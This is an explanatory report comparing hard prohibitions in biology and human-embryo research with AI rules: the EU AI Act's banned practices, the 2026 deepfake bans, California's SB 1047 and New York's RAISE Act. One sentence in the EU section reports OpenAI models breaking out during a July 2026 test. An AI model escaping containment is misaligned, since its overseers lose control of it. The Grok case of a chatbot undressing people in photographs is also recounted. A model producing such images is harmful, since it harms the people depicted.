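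Under the 2017 framework, a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services weighed the risks and benefits of the riskiest experiments. This case-by-case review replaced the pause, though no new safety method justified the change, as one had in 1976. The Biden administration issued a broader framework in 2024. According to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), critics have long argued that none of these policies restricted the most dangerous experiments.

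President Trump went much further in May 2025 with an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials wrote a new policy. The definition NIH issued in June covers research that could cause disease by making an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or easier to spread, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), a notice to the university's researchers. The Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky 'gain of function' research 'effective immediately'* reports that NIH gave scientists until the end of June to say whether their grants complied.

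About half of the 40 projects the government suspended concerned tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an unlikely source of the sudden pandemic that had worried people since 2011. Officials also stopped some antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. The 2025 definition describes the danger in general terms and covered work that hardly anyone had complained about, while the 2014 pause named three kinds of virus and covered less research.

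The order gave officials 120 days to produce the new policy, but they took more than fourteen months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, and the administration released it on 28 July. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director presents it as the first "explicit prohibition" on this research.

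The policy bars federal funding for research on a biological agent that meets two tests. The research must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and it must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules)
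- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

This prohibition has an outcome-based definition, but a footnote softens it. According to the footnote, some of the research will help to develop medical countermeasures, and that potential benefit "should be weighed against the potential negative societal consequences". A scientist can therefore weigh benefits when deciding whether the ban applies at all.

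There is also a large grey area of research that "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes, which is eligible for funding only after an independent body reviews it. Before that review, the lead scientist must attest in writing whether the project falls into either category. For a borderline project, the scientist must also submit a plan showing how changes to the experiment will keep it out of the banned category. Each year, the review body can audit up to a quarter of the attestations that a project falls into neither category. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current funding and be barred from new life-sciences funding for up to five years.

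Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks its purpose is to frighten people away from infectious-disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the categories were too broad, and its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Wain-Hobson (2026) was much more positive in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, written for Biosafety Now, a group critical of risky virology. He approved of reviewing grey areas case by case, since no list can anticipate everything biologists will do.

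NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspended projects on hold until agencies have published guidance on applying the policy and the review body exists. The deadline was 18 October for the body and 17 November for the guidance, although another passage of the policy allows agencies until January 2027. As of early December 2026, NIH had apparently not published its guidance, so the interim limit from May 2025 was probably still in force after about 19 months.

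In 1976, a researcher with a stalled experiment could build a better laboratory. A tuberculosis researcher today can do very little about the current suspension, because it ends only when officials finish their own work, and they face no penalty for being late. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill has the same design.

AI appears in the policy mostly as an exemption. Scientists may use federal money to design a new form of a pathogen on a computer, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The policy applies to the design once someone proposes to make the organism. The government was willing to ban the laboratory work outright, but it chose to learn about the software first. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that a White House group will monitor how AI and biology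 are coming together.

### The 14-day limit on human embryos

In 1978, doctors in England delivered the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation. The technique created human embryos outside the body, where scientists could study them. The British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend what the law should allow. In 1984, the committee proposed that research should be legal under licence and that keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory beyond 14 days after fertilisation should be a crime.

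The committee chose 14 days because of the primitive streak, a faint line of cells that appears at about that time and marks where the body's axis will be. Until then an embryo can still split into twins, so some people argue that it isn't yet one individual. Some members rejected this reasoning, and three members wanted no embryo research at all. Warnock later said that a limit everyone could understand mattered more than the exact number.

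Parliament took six years to act. In 1985 a bill to ban all embryo research won a large majority in its first major vote but ran out of time. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body that year, and researchers followed its rules, including the 14-day limit, until Parliament passed a law.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 combined a hard prohibition with adaptive regulation. It created a regulator that decides which projects to license, and applicants have to show that their work serves a purpose listed in the law and needs human embryos. The regulator cannot license research on an embryo after the primitive streak appears or after 14 days, whichever comes first, however good the case is. A scientist who continues past that limit faces up to ten years in prison. Parliament added research purposes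 in 2001 and overhauled the Act in 2008, but kept the 14-day limit both times.

For about 25 years the limit barely affected research, because scientists could not keep embryos alive for much more than a week. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York grew them for 12 to 13 days and stopped to stay within the rule. Researchers now had a reason to want it changed, because they know little about the weeks after day 14, when the basic plan of the body forms and some pregnancies fail.

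Until May 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research, a professional body whose guidelines many institutions follow, listed growing embryos past 14 days as a prohibited activity. It then removed this from the list, called for public discussion, and suggested that committees could consider individual proposals where the public supported longer research and the law allowed it. British law did not change. The British regulator supported a 28-day limit in 2024, but only Parliament can change the law.

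Supporters of an extension think the old limit reflects what was possible in 1984 and now blocks useful medicine. Opponents reply that a limit does little if it is moved as soon as scientists reach it, and that people who accepted embryo research because of the 14-day promise would have good reason to feel cheated. Both arguments have merit. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue*, part of a review of the rule, invited members of the British public to consider different ways of governing future embryo research.

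Scientists can also study early development without embryos, by coaxing stem cells into structures that resemble them. Because these structures don't come from a fertilised egg, the 14-day limit in the British Act does not clearly cover them. *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) presents an ethical framework for such research from the biologist Naomi Moris and colleagues. France faces similar questions about embryos and embryo models in the next revision of its bioethics law, which *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) discusses. The drafters of the 1990 Act counted the days from fertilisation, a step that biologists could skip decades later. A compute threshold for AI could become outdated in a similar way.

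### What made these limits workable, and whether AI has it

In 1974 few laboratories could do the experiments that worried Berg, and most of the people in them knew each other. Frontier AI is similar in that only a handful of companies can train the largest models, but the similarity may not last. Recombinant DNA work spread to universities everywhere within a few years, and NIH coped by requiring a committee at each one. Once a developer releases a model for download, its users don't share an institution that could host such a committee.

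No government body controls AI developers' funding the way NIH controls biologists' grants. NIH (2026), in a comparison of the old recombinant DNA guidelines and their draft replacement, calls compliance with the guidelines a "term and condition of award". NIH could therefore impose detailed rules without an act of Congress and punish violations by withdrawing grants. Private companies pay for frontier models out of investment and sales, so a government that wants to stop them needs a statute. The White House has the same problem with privately funded virology. The law firm Jones Day (2026) points to the statement in the White House's policy that "additional statutory action is required" to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research.

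Private money also gives people a stronger incentive to break a limit. A biologist who obeyed the Berg letter risked a few months' delay, and rivals had agreed to the same delay. An AI company that stops alone has no assurance that its rivals will stop too. In January 2017 AI researchers met at Asilomar, partly in tribute to the 1975 meeting there, and agreed on 23 principles for beneficial AI, none of which required anyone to stop a particular experiment.

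An inspector can easily establish an embryo's age from the date of fertilisation in the laboratory's records. The nearest equivalent in AI is training compute, which developers can also record, but it is only a proxy. Gain-of-function research is more like AI in this respect, because nobody can be certain whether a change to a virus will make it more transmissible until somebody has made and tested it. This is largely why the American policy depends on words such as "substantial risk".

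The Sanders–Casar bill contains both kinds of limit. Its pause at 10²⁵ operations would stop work that companies are already doing, as the 2014 and 2025 funding pauses did, and would meet resistance at once. Like the 14-day limit in 1990, its permanent ban on superintelligence forbids something nobody is known to have done yet, so obeying it might be easy at first. But AI developers have no measure that shows when they are about to reach the limit, whereas embryo researchers in 2016 could count the days and stop on day 13.

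## The EU AI Act: bans on uses that applied before the rest of the law

The European Union banned certain uses of AI first and has been phasing in more flexible rules since. Its AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Six months later, Article 5 outlawed social scoring and seven other practices, while companies making AI for hiring or medical devices still had at least 18 months to prepare. In the original timetable, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu (2024), most rules applied by August 2026 and the last main group by August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed some of these rules and added two bans.

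| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models, and fines for breaking the bans |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's powers to enforce the general-purpose duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Two bans on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
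| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

The Act allows high-risk systems, but their developers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Technical standards are supposed to supply the details. The EU postponed these duties because the standards were late and many countries had been slow to set up regulators. Duball (2026), in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reported that the Commission, the EU's executive, also missed a deadline, releasing guidance due in February 2026 as a draft in May.

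In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting the high-risk duties once it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or on the dates in the table at the latest. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, kept only the dates. The duties will therefore start on those dates even if the standards are late again, unless the EU passes another postponement.

Until then, high-risk systems can stay on the market under whatever other laws cover them. A moratorium would have kept them off the market while officials delayed the duties. Most systems already on sale when the duties begin won't have to meet them unless their design changes significantly.

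The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, two days before the Commission issued its guidelines on them. Bans need less preparation than rules that rely on technical standards, which must be written before companies can follow them. A company can obey a ban by not selling the product, provided it can tell what is forbidden.

### What Article 5 prohibits

The original list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter II*, covers:

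- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation in ways that cause significant harm
- scoring people on their behaviour or personality, if this leads to disproportionate treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
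- building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data, such as faces, to infer individuals' race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation
- identifying people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement, with exceptions

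The legal study *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025) divides the Act's bans into absolute and relative prohibitions and finds that their reach is limited. The ban on scraping facial images is among the firmest, since it has no exceptions and requires no proof of harm. Most of the others apply only to a particular purpose, setting or result.

The Act generally exempts free and open-source AI systems, but Orrick's *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on the Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that this exemption doesn't cover prohibited practices.

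### Two bans taken apart

Suppose a companion chatbot persuades a lonely user to spend her savings on virtual gifts. An authority would have to establish several things to find that the chatbot's maker broke the ban on manipulation.

For the ban to apply, the chatbot must have used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The company will probably call them ordinary persuasion, which is legal. The techniques must also have had the aim or effect of materially distorting the user's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. Because an effect is enough, the authority needn't prove that the company wanted her to lose her savings, although the word "purposefully" leaves room to argue about intent. She must have made a decision she would not otherwise have made, and nobody can directly observe what she would otherwise have decided. The decision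 must also have caused significant harm to her or someone else, or been reasonably likely to.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the ban applies only if all of these conditions are met. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and whether it is significant depends on factors such as its severity, its duration and how vulnerable the person is. One example is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Users may feel stress and discomfort as they quit, but the Commission does not count this as significant harm, so the chatbot is normally legal.

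None of these conditions requires weighing a chatbot's benefits against its harms, so the ban is still a hard prohibition. In Kaplow's terms, though, it is closer to a standard than to a rule, because an authority or court settles much of its content after someone has acted. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator, tells companies in *Prohibited practices* that applying Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment.

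The ban on remote biometric identification does balance competing interests. It covers systems that recognize people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. It applies only when the comparison is made without significant delay, in a physical place open to the public, and for law enforcement. It doesn't cover a shop that scans for known shoplifters for its own purposes, though data-protection law may forbid the scanning. Nor does it cover police who search recorded footage days later, which falls under the lighter rules for high-risk systems.

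Police may still use real-time identification when it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- finding missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in certain serious crimes, such as murder or armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

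A country must first pass a law allowing such uses. A judge or independent authority must then approve each one, although in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the results. The police must also consider how much harm could follow from not using the system, and how using it would affect the rights of everyone concerned.

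In a country that has passed such a law, this works much more like a licensing scheme than a hard prohibition. Without such a law, the full ban remains in place and police can't use the technology in this way at all.

### Who can change the list

The Commission can add high-risk uses to the Act by itself, subject to a veto by Parliament or the Council. To add or remove a ban in Article 5, however, it must propose a new law, which Parliament and the Council must both pass. Companies therefore can't get rid of a ban by persuading a regulator, but the EU also can't respond to a new danger with a ban in a few weeks.

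*Article 112*, the Act's review clause, requires the European Commission to assess once a year whether the list of bans needs amending and to send its findings to Parliament and the Council. The Commission must also propose amendments where necessary. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, must develop a method for judging which new systems belong on the list.

The first of these yearly reports, the European Commission's *Rapport adopté en application de l'article 112, paragraphe 1* (2026), reached the Council on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. In the same month, negotiators agreed on the only additions so far. These resulted more from a scandal and a bill already going through Parliament than from the review.

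National governments have limited power to add their own bans. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, describes the Act as product-safety legislation that prevents countries from imposing restrictions it doesn't authorize. The biometric rules are an exception because they explicitly allow countries to be stricter.

### The bans added in 2026

The Omnibus began as a bill to simplify the Act, and the Commission's version contained no new bans. Around the turn of the year, users of the social network X found that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs. According to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), Grok helped produce millions of sexually explicit images without consent, including some of children. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, told Entrevue that the Commission had lacked the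 tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the problem. He thought that instead of reprimanding platforms, "we should tackle the technology behind it and ban ...".

Parliament and the Council added two bans to Article 5. One covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, made without explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. Both applied from 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the Grok scandal, which is fast for EU legislation.

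The new bans treat users and providers differently. A user breaks them only by using a system to make the forbidden material on purpose, so accidental output doesn't count. A provider breaks them by offering a system intended for making that material. A provider also breaks them by offering a system intended for something else if it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material out of it without significant technical modification.

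This second route is the closest Article 5 comes to a capability ban. Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data-protection authority has said that the rules concern a system's intended purpose and use, not the technology itself, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026). That is true of the first route, but under the second a provider can break the law with a general image generator it never meant to be misused. Even so, the law forbids selling such a generator only if it lacks safeguards, and the Omnibus explicitly leaves companies free to develop one.

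The ban also adapts without being amended. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. They might include removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse, or filtering its output. As these methods improve, relying on a filter that was good enough in 2026 may become illegal. Legislators could write the ban this way because developers already know some methods that work reasonably well. Nobody can yet claim that developers have such methods for preventing a loss of control over a highly capable system.

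The Omnibus allows for legitimate testing of safeguards where national law recognizes a defence for it. A company can't check whether its safeguards work without trying to defeat them, and with child abuse material that could itself be a crime.

The first new ban might miss some of the images that caused the outrage. Those images included a fake picture of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which cites Politico. The Omnibus excludes partly nude images that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity, and this exclusion probably covers most bikini pictures.

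### Enforcement up to December 2026

No authority appears to have announced a fine or a formal decision under Article 5 by early December 2026, 22 months after the first bans took effect. This could mean that companies obeyed, that nobody checked, or both.

A company that breaks the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms, the limit is the lower of the two. But the penalty rules did not take effect until six months after the bans. Governments had until August 2025 to name the regulators who would apply them, but UA.News reports that fifteen months later Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had not done so, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

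The AI Office now supervises many of the largest companies directly. The Omnibus gave it sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for those built into very large online platforms. Grok on X seems to qualify on both grounds. The Office can inspect premises, demand access to systems and make a company's promises legally binding. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

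Individuals can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) notes. People who work with companies under the AI Office's supervision can also report violations anonymously, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

On the first day of the new bans, nine of the ten most popular "undressing" websites in the EU were still accessible, according to the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. In its first announced step, the Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop such apps from spreading. Many of the apps' makers are small or outside Europe, so pressuring the app stores that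 distribute them may work better than trying to fine each maker.

Hungary tested the biometric ban in March 2025, when its parliament passed a law that allowed the authorities to ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Civil liberties groups argued that this violated Article 5, since attending a march is far less serious than the crimes that the exceptions require. Part of the argument was about whether police act in "real time" if they take still images from cameras and check them against a database soon afterwards. The Act defines real-time identification as happening without significant delay, but doesn't specify how many minutes that allows.

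### Dangerous capabilities

Article 5 would not stop a company from building a model that can help someone make a biological weapon. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the article prohibits practices, not the AI systems themselves. The Act also mostly exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, so Article 5 would not have covered the OpenAI models that broke out during a test in July 2026.

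The Act deals with dangerous capabilities through duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, roughly the risk that a highly capable model causes serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the number at which the Sanders–Casar pause would begin. Under the Act, a developer that crosses this threshold can continue, but it must notify the Commission within two weeks. It may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk, and it can change the threshold without a new law.

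Developers of these models must test them, including by red teaming. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The Act doesn't specify how much risk is too much. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds detail and names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories decide in advance how much risk they would accept and promise to go ahead with a model only if its risks stay within that limit.

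A signatory has therefore accepted a kind of conditional ban, but it writes the condition itself, and the Commission can object if the condition is too lax. The Omnibus describes the code as having "limited legal effect", and following it does not create a legal presumption that a developer has complied with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A member of the European Parliament complained of possible discrepancies between the code and the Act, which led the European Ombudsman to ask the Commission for an explanation (*Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

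Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself and to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. As under the FRONTIER Act, such an order would follow an inquiry into a particular model, and the developer can keep selling the model until then. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the duties. The maximum fine for breaching these duties is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A large company can therefore be fined more than twice as much for using AI to read its employees' emotions as for neglecting the risk that its model helps to cause a catastrophe.

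The difference in fines makes some sense if it reflects how sure legislators were. They knew what emotion recognition at work was and had decided they didn't want it, but they didn't know which models would be dangerous or what precautions would be enough, so they asked developers to find out. Someone who believes a catastrophe caused by such a model could be permanent will think these priorities should be reversed.

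### Objections from rights groups and industry

Rights groups wanted a complete ban on remote biometric identification in public places. They objected that police would buy cameras and software for the exceptional cases and then have a strong reason to use them more widely. They also pointed out that the ban on emotion recognition protects employees and students but not migrants at a border or suspects in a police station, and that the Act exempts national security entirely.

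Defenders of the exceptions reply that few governments would accept a law that barred police from using the best available tool to find a kidnapped child. Requiring a judge's approval also gives people more protection than they had in countries with no specific rules. These points are reasonable but depend on independent judges and on governments that respect the limits, and the Hungarian case suggests that some governments will not.

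Critics of the new ban on intimate images are more worried about proof. Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate quoted by Attack of the Fanboy, thinks that protecting only identifiable people sets too high a bar for victims. The researcher Silvia Semenzin wants whoever makes or shares an image to have to prove consent. The Omnibus partly addresses this, because providers of systems for making intimate images should build in a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. That does little for victims when the tool's provider ignored the law.

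Companies complained mostly about vagueness. By the time the first bans took effect, Tasos Stampelos of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had called the Act "not perfect" but "very much needed", according to NBC Los Angeles' *EU kicks off landmark AI law enforcement*. He stressed that compliance would depend on the standards and guidelines that followed. The new bans also began to apply before their guidelines were final. The Commission opened draft guidelines for comment in December 2026 and accepted comments until 8 January 2027, five weeks after the bans had started.

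Some vagueness is useful, because a company could get around a list of forbidden manipulation techniques by inventing a new one. Vagueness also matters less to companies whose products are clearly outside the ban, which is probably most of them. It is a bigger problem for makers of companion chatbots and personalized advertising, who earn money by influencing people. The Commission's guidelines can help them but are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what "significant harm" means, and it can't do so until somebody brings a case.

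## American state laws: from a bar on unsafe release to disclosure and audit

California's legislature in August 2024 and New York's in June 2025 passed bills that, in slightly different words, barred developers from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of a very large harm. This rule might have stopped a company from selling a model that helps people make biological weapons, which the EU's bans would not do. California's governor vetoed the first bill, and New York's governor had the rule taken out of the second. The laws that states have adopted instead require developers to publish safety plans, report accidents and, in Illinois, hire an auditor.

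### The release bar in California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and to some expensively fine-tuned versions of them. Under the bill, a developer "shall not" make such a model available to customers or the public "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it will "cause or materially enable a critical harm". The same clause barred the developer from using a model that posed this risk for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance, so the company couldn't have used it to write its own software, for example.

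The bill listed four kinds of critical harm:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it
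- other grave harms of comparable severity

It set no numerical threshold for "mass casualties". It also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so harm from a model repeating a chemistry textbook would not have counted.

The word "unreasonable" makes the clause a standard, although it is worded like a ban. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety plan, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with the plans of companies with similarly powerful models. That comparison would have given courts something concrete to examine, but it would also have lowered the standard if the whole industry were careless.

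SB 1047 would not have required developers to get the state's permission to release a model. If the attorney general thought a model was too dangerous, the state would have had to make that case in court. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi points out that reasonable care is the default standard in common law and concludes that "No one ever has to 'prove' anything". This is right about the standard, but developers would have had to test their models, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, hire an independent auditor every year and send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance.

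The fine for a first violation could have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. These fines would have applied only if the violation had hurt someone, led to property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. In other cases, the attorney general could have asked a court to order the company to stop.

SB 1047 would also have required a developer, before training began, to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run, the model and every derivative the developer controlled. This requirement was much more definite than the bar on release, since an inspector could ask for a demonstration. But it didn't cover copies that other people had downloaded, and the developer's own safety plan would have set the conditions for a shutdown.

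Part of the bill was adaptive. A state agency would have updated the compute thresholds by January 2027 and every year after, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. If the agency missed its deadline, the original thresholds would have stayed in force. Developers would therefore still have had a rule to follow, though an outdated one. In Europe, makers of high-risk systems were left with no new duties because officials were slow.

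### Why the governor vetoed it

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He objected mainly to which models the bill covered. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so a law aimed at the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on a large model's most basic functions, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted evidence-based rules that could keep pace with the technology.

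Newsom was right that size is a poor proxy for danger. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but the statute fixed the $100 million cost floor, adjusting it only for inflation, so a dangerous model that cost less to train would still have been exempt. That supports covering more models, but the law he signed a year later has the same 10²⁶ threshold and imposes its main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom did not specifically mention the bar on unsafe release in his veto message.

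Much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, had opposed the bill, according to Gluck's (2024) *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), thanked the governor and said that SB 1047 "would have stifled AI innovation". The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had supported it. Wiener argued for acting before an accident, saying, "We have a history with technology of waiting for harms to happen" (quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*).

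### New York passes the bar and then removes it

Under a shorter bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The bill imposed no shutdown duty, and its definition of critical harm included a casualty figure.

Governor Kathy Hochul had until December to sign or veto the bill. New York governors can also sign a bill on condition that the legislature promptly passes agreed "chapter amendments" to it, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act on those terms on 19 December 2025. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) repeals the original article in full and replaces it with a text based on California's SB 53.

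| | Text passed in June 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing an unsafe model | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Harm covered | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training compute | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
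| Developer's own use of a model | Counts as deployment | Does not count, but the developer must send the state summaries of any risk assessments |
| Smaller models trained to copy a frontier model | Covered above a $5 million compute cost | No specific coverage |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

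The release bar was removed at the governor's request. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) traces the removal to her chapter amendments. She explained in a memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

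The bar may have been law for about a week. The bill Hochul signed was due to take effect on its ninetieth day, 19 March 2026, and she didn't sign the amendments until 27 March. There is no sign that anybody enforced the bar.

Critics suspected that lobbying was the real reason. Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Hochul's opening offer was to replace the whole bill with California's law, almost word for word. A group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had spent more than $300,000 that year opposing AI regulation in New York, and a political fund financed by the same firm and OpenAI's president had just launched an advertisement attacking the bill's sponsor, Assembly Member Alex Bores. One anonymous source thought that the fund had "scared her". Hochul's spokesperson denied that donations had any influence, and Bores himself had held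 a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for her campaign. The timing is suggestive but doesn't prove much. Her proposal apparently went further than the local industry group, Tech:NYC, had asked for.

The sponsors won some things back. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes a new state office to oversee AI developers, the 72-hour reporting deadline, and a requirement that safety plans explain in "detail" how a developer handles each risk. California's law requires only that plans explain how the developer "approaches" these risks. Bores said the result proved that California's law was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

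### What the disclosure laws require

The final RAISE Act mainly requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model has catastrophic capabilities, what it does about them, and how it reviews its precautions when deciding whether to release the model. By the time it releases a model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about the risk.

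Because the law requires a developer to comply with its own framework, a developer that breaks it can be fined. If the framework promises to hold back any model that could help to make a biological weapon, that promise is enforceable. In effect, each company decides which models it is barred from releasing. The company can also change its framework. It must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but the law doesn't require it to wait before releasing a model under the new terms.

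The final text contains one firm prohibition. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the new office's costs. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact details. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day. The prohibition covers harmless and dangerous models alike, and a developer that has filed and paid can legally release either.

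California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, supplied most of this structure. Its fines are capped at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Under the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), as in New York, those incidents include theft of a model. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed the category before passing the bill by limiting certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Developers therefore do not have to report near misses of those kinds, even though near misses are what a regulator would most like to learn from.

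Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires a yearly independent audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies this audit as the significant step beyond the California and New York laws. SB 315 takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit duties don't begin until January 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

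The Illinois audits are narrower than those in California's SB 1047, which would have checked whether a developer met the statute's requirements, including the release bar. The Illinois audits are meant to confirm that companies comply "with their own standards", as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights writes in *Show Your Work* (2026). An auditor can therefore fault a company for running only six of the ten tests it promised, but probably not for promising only six.

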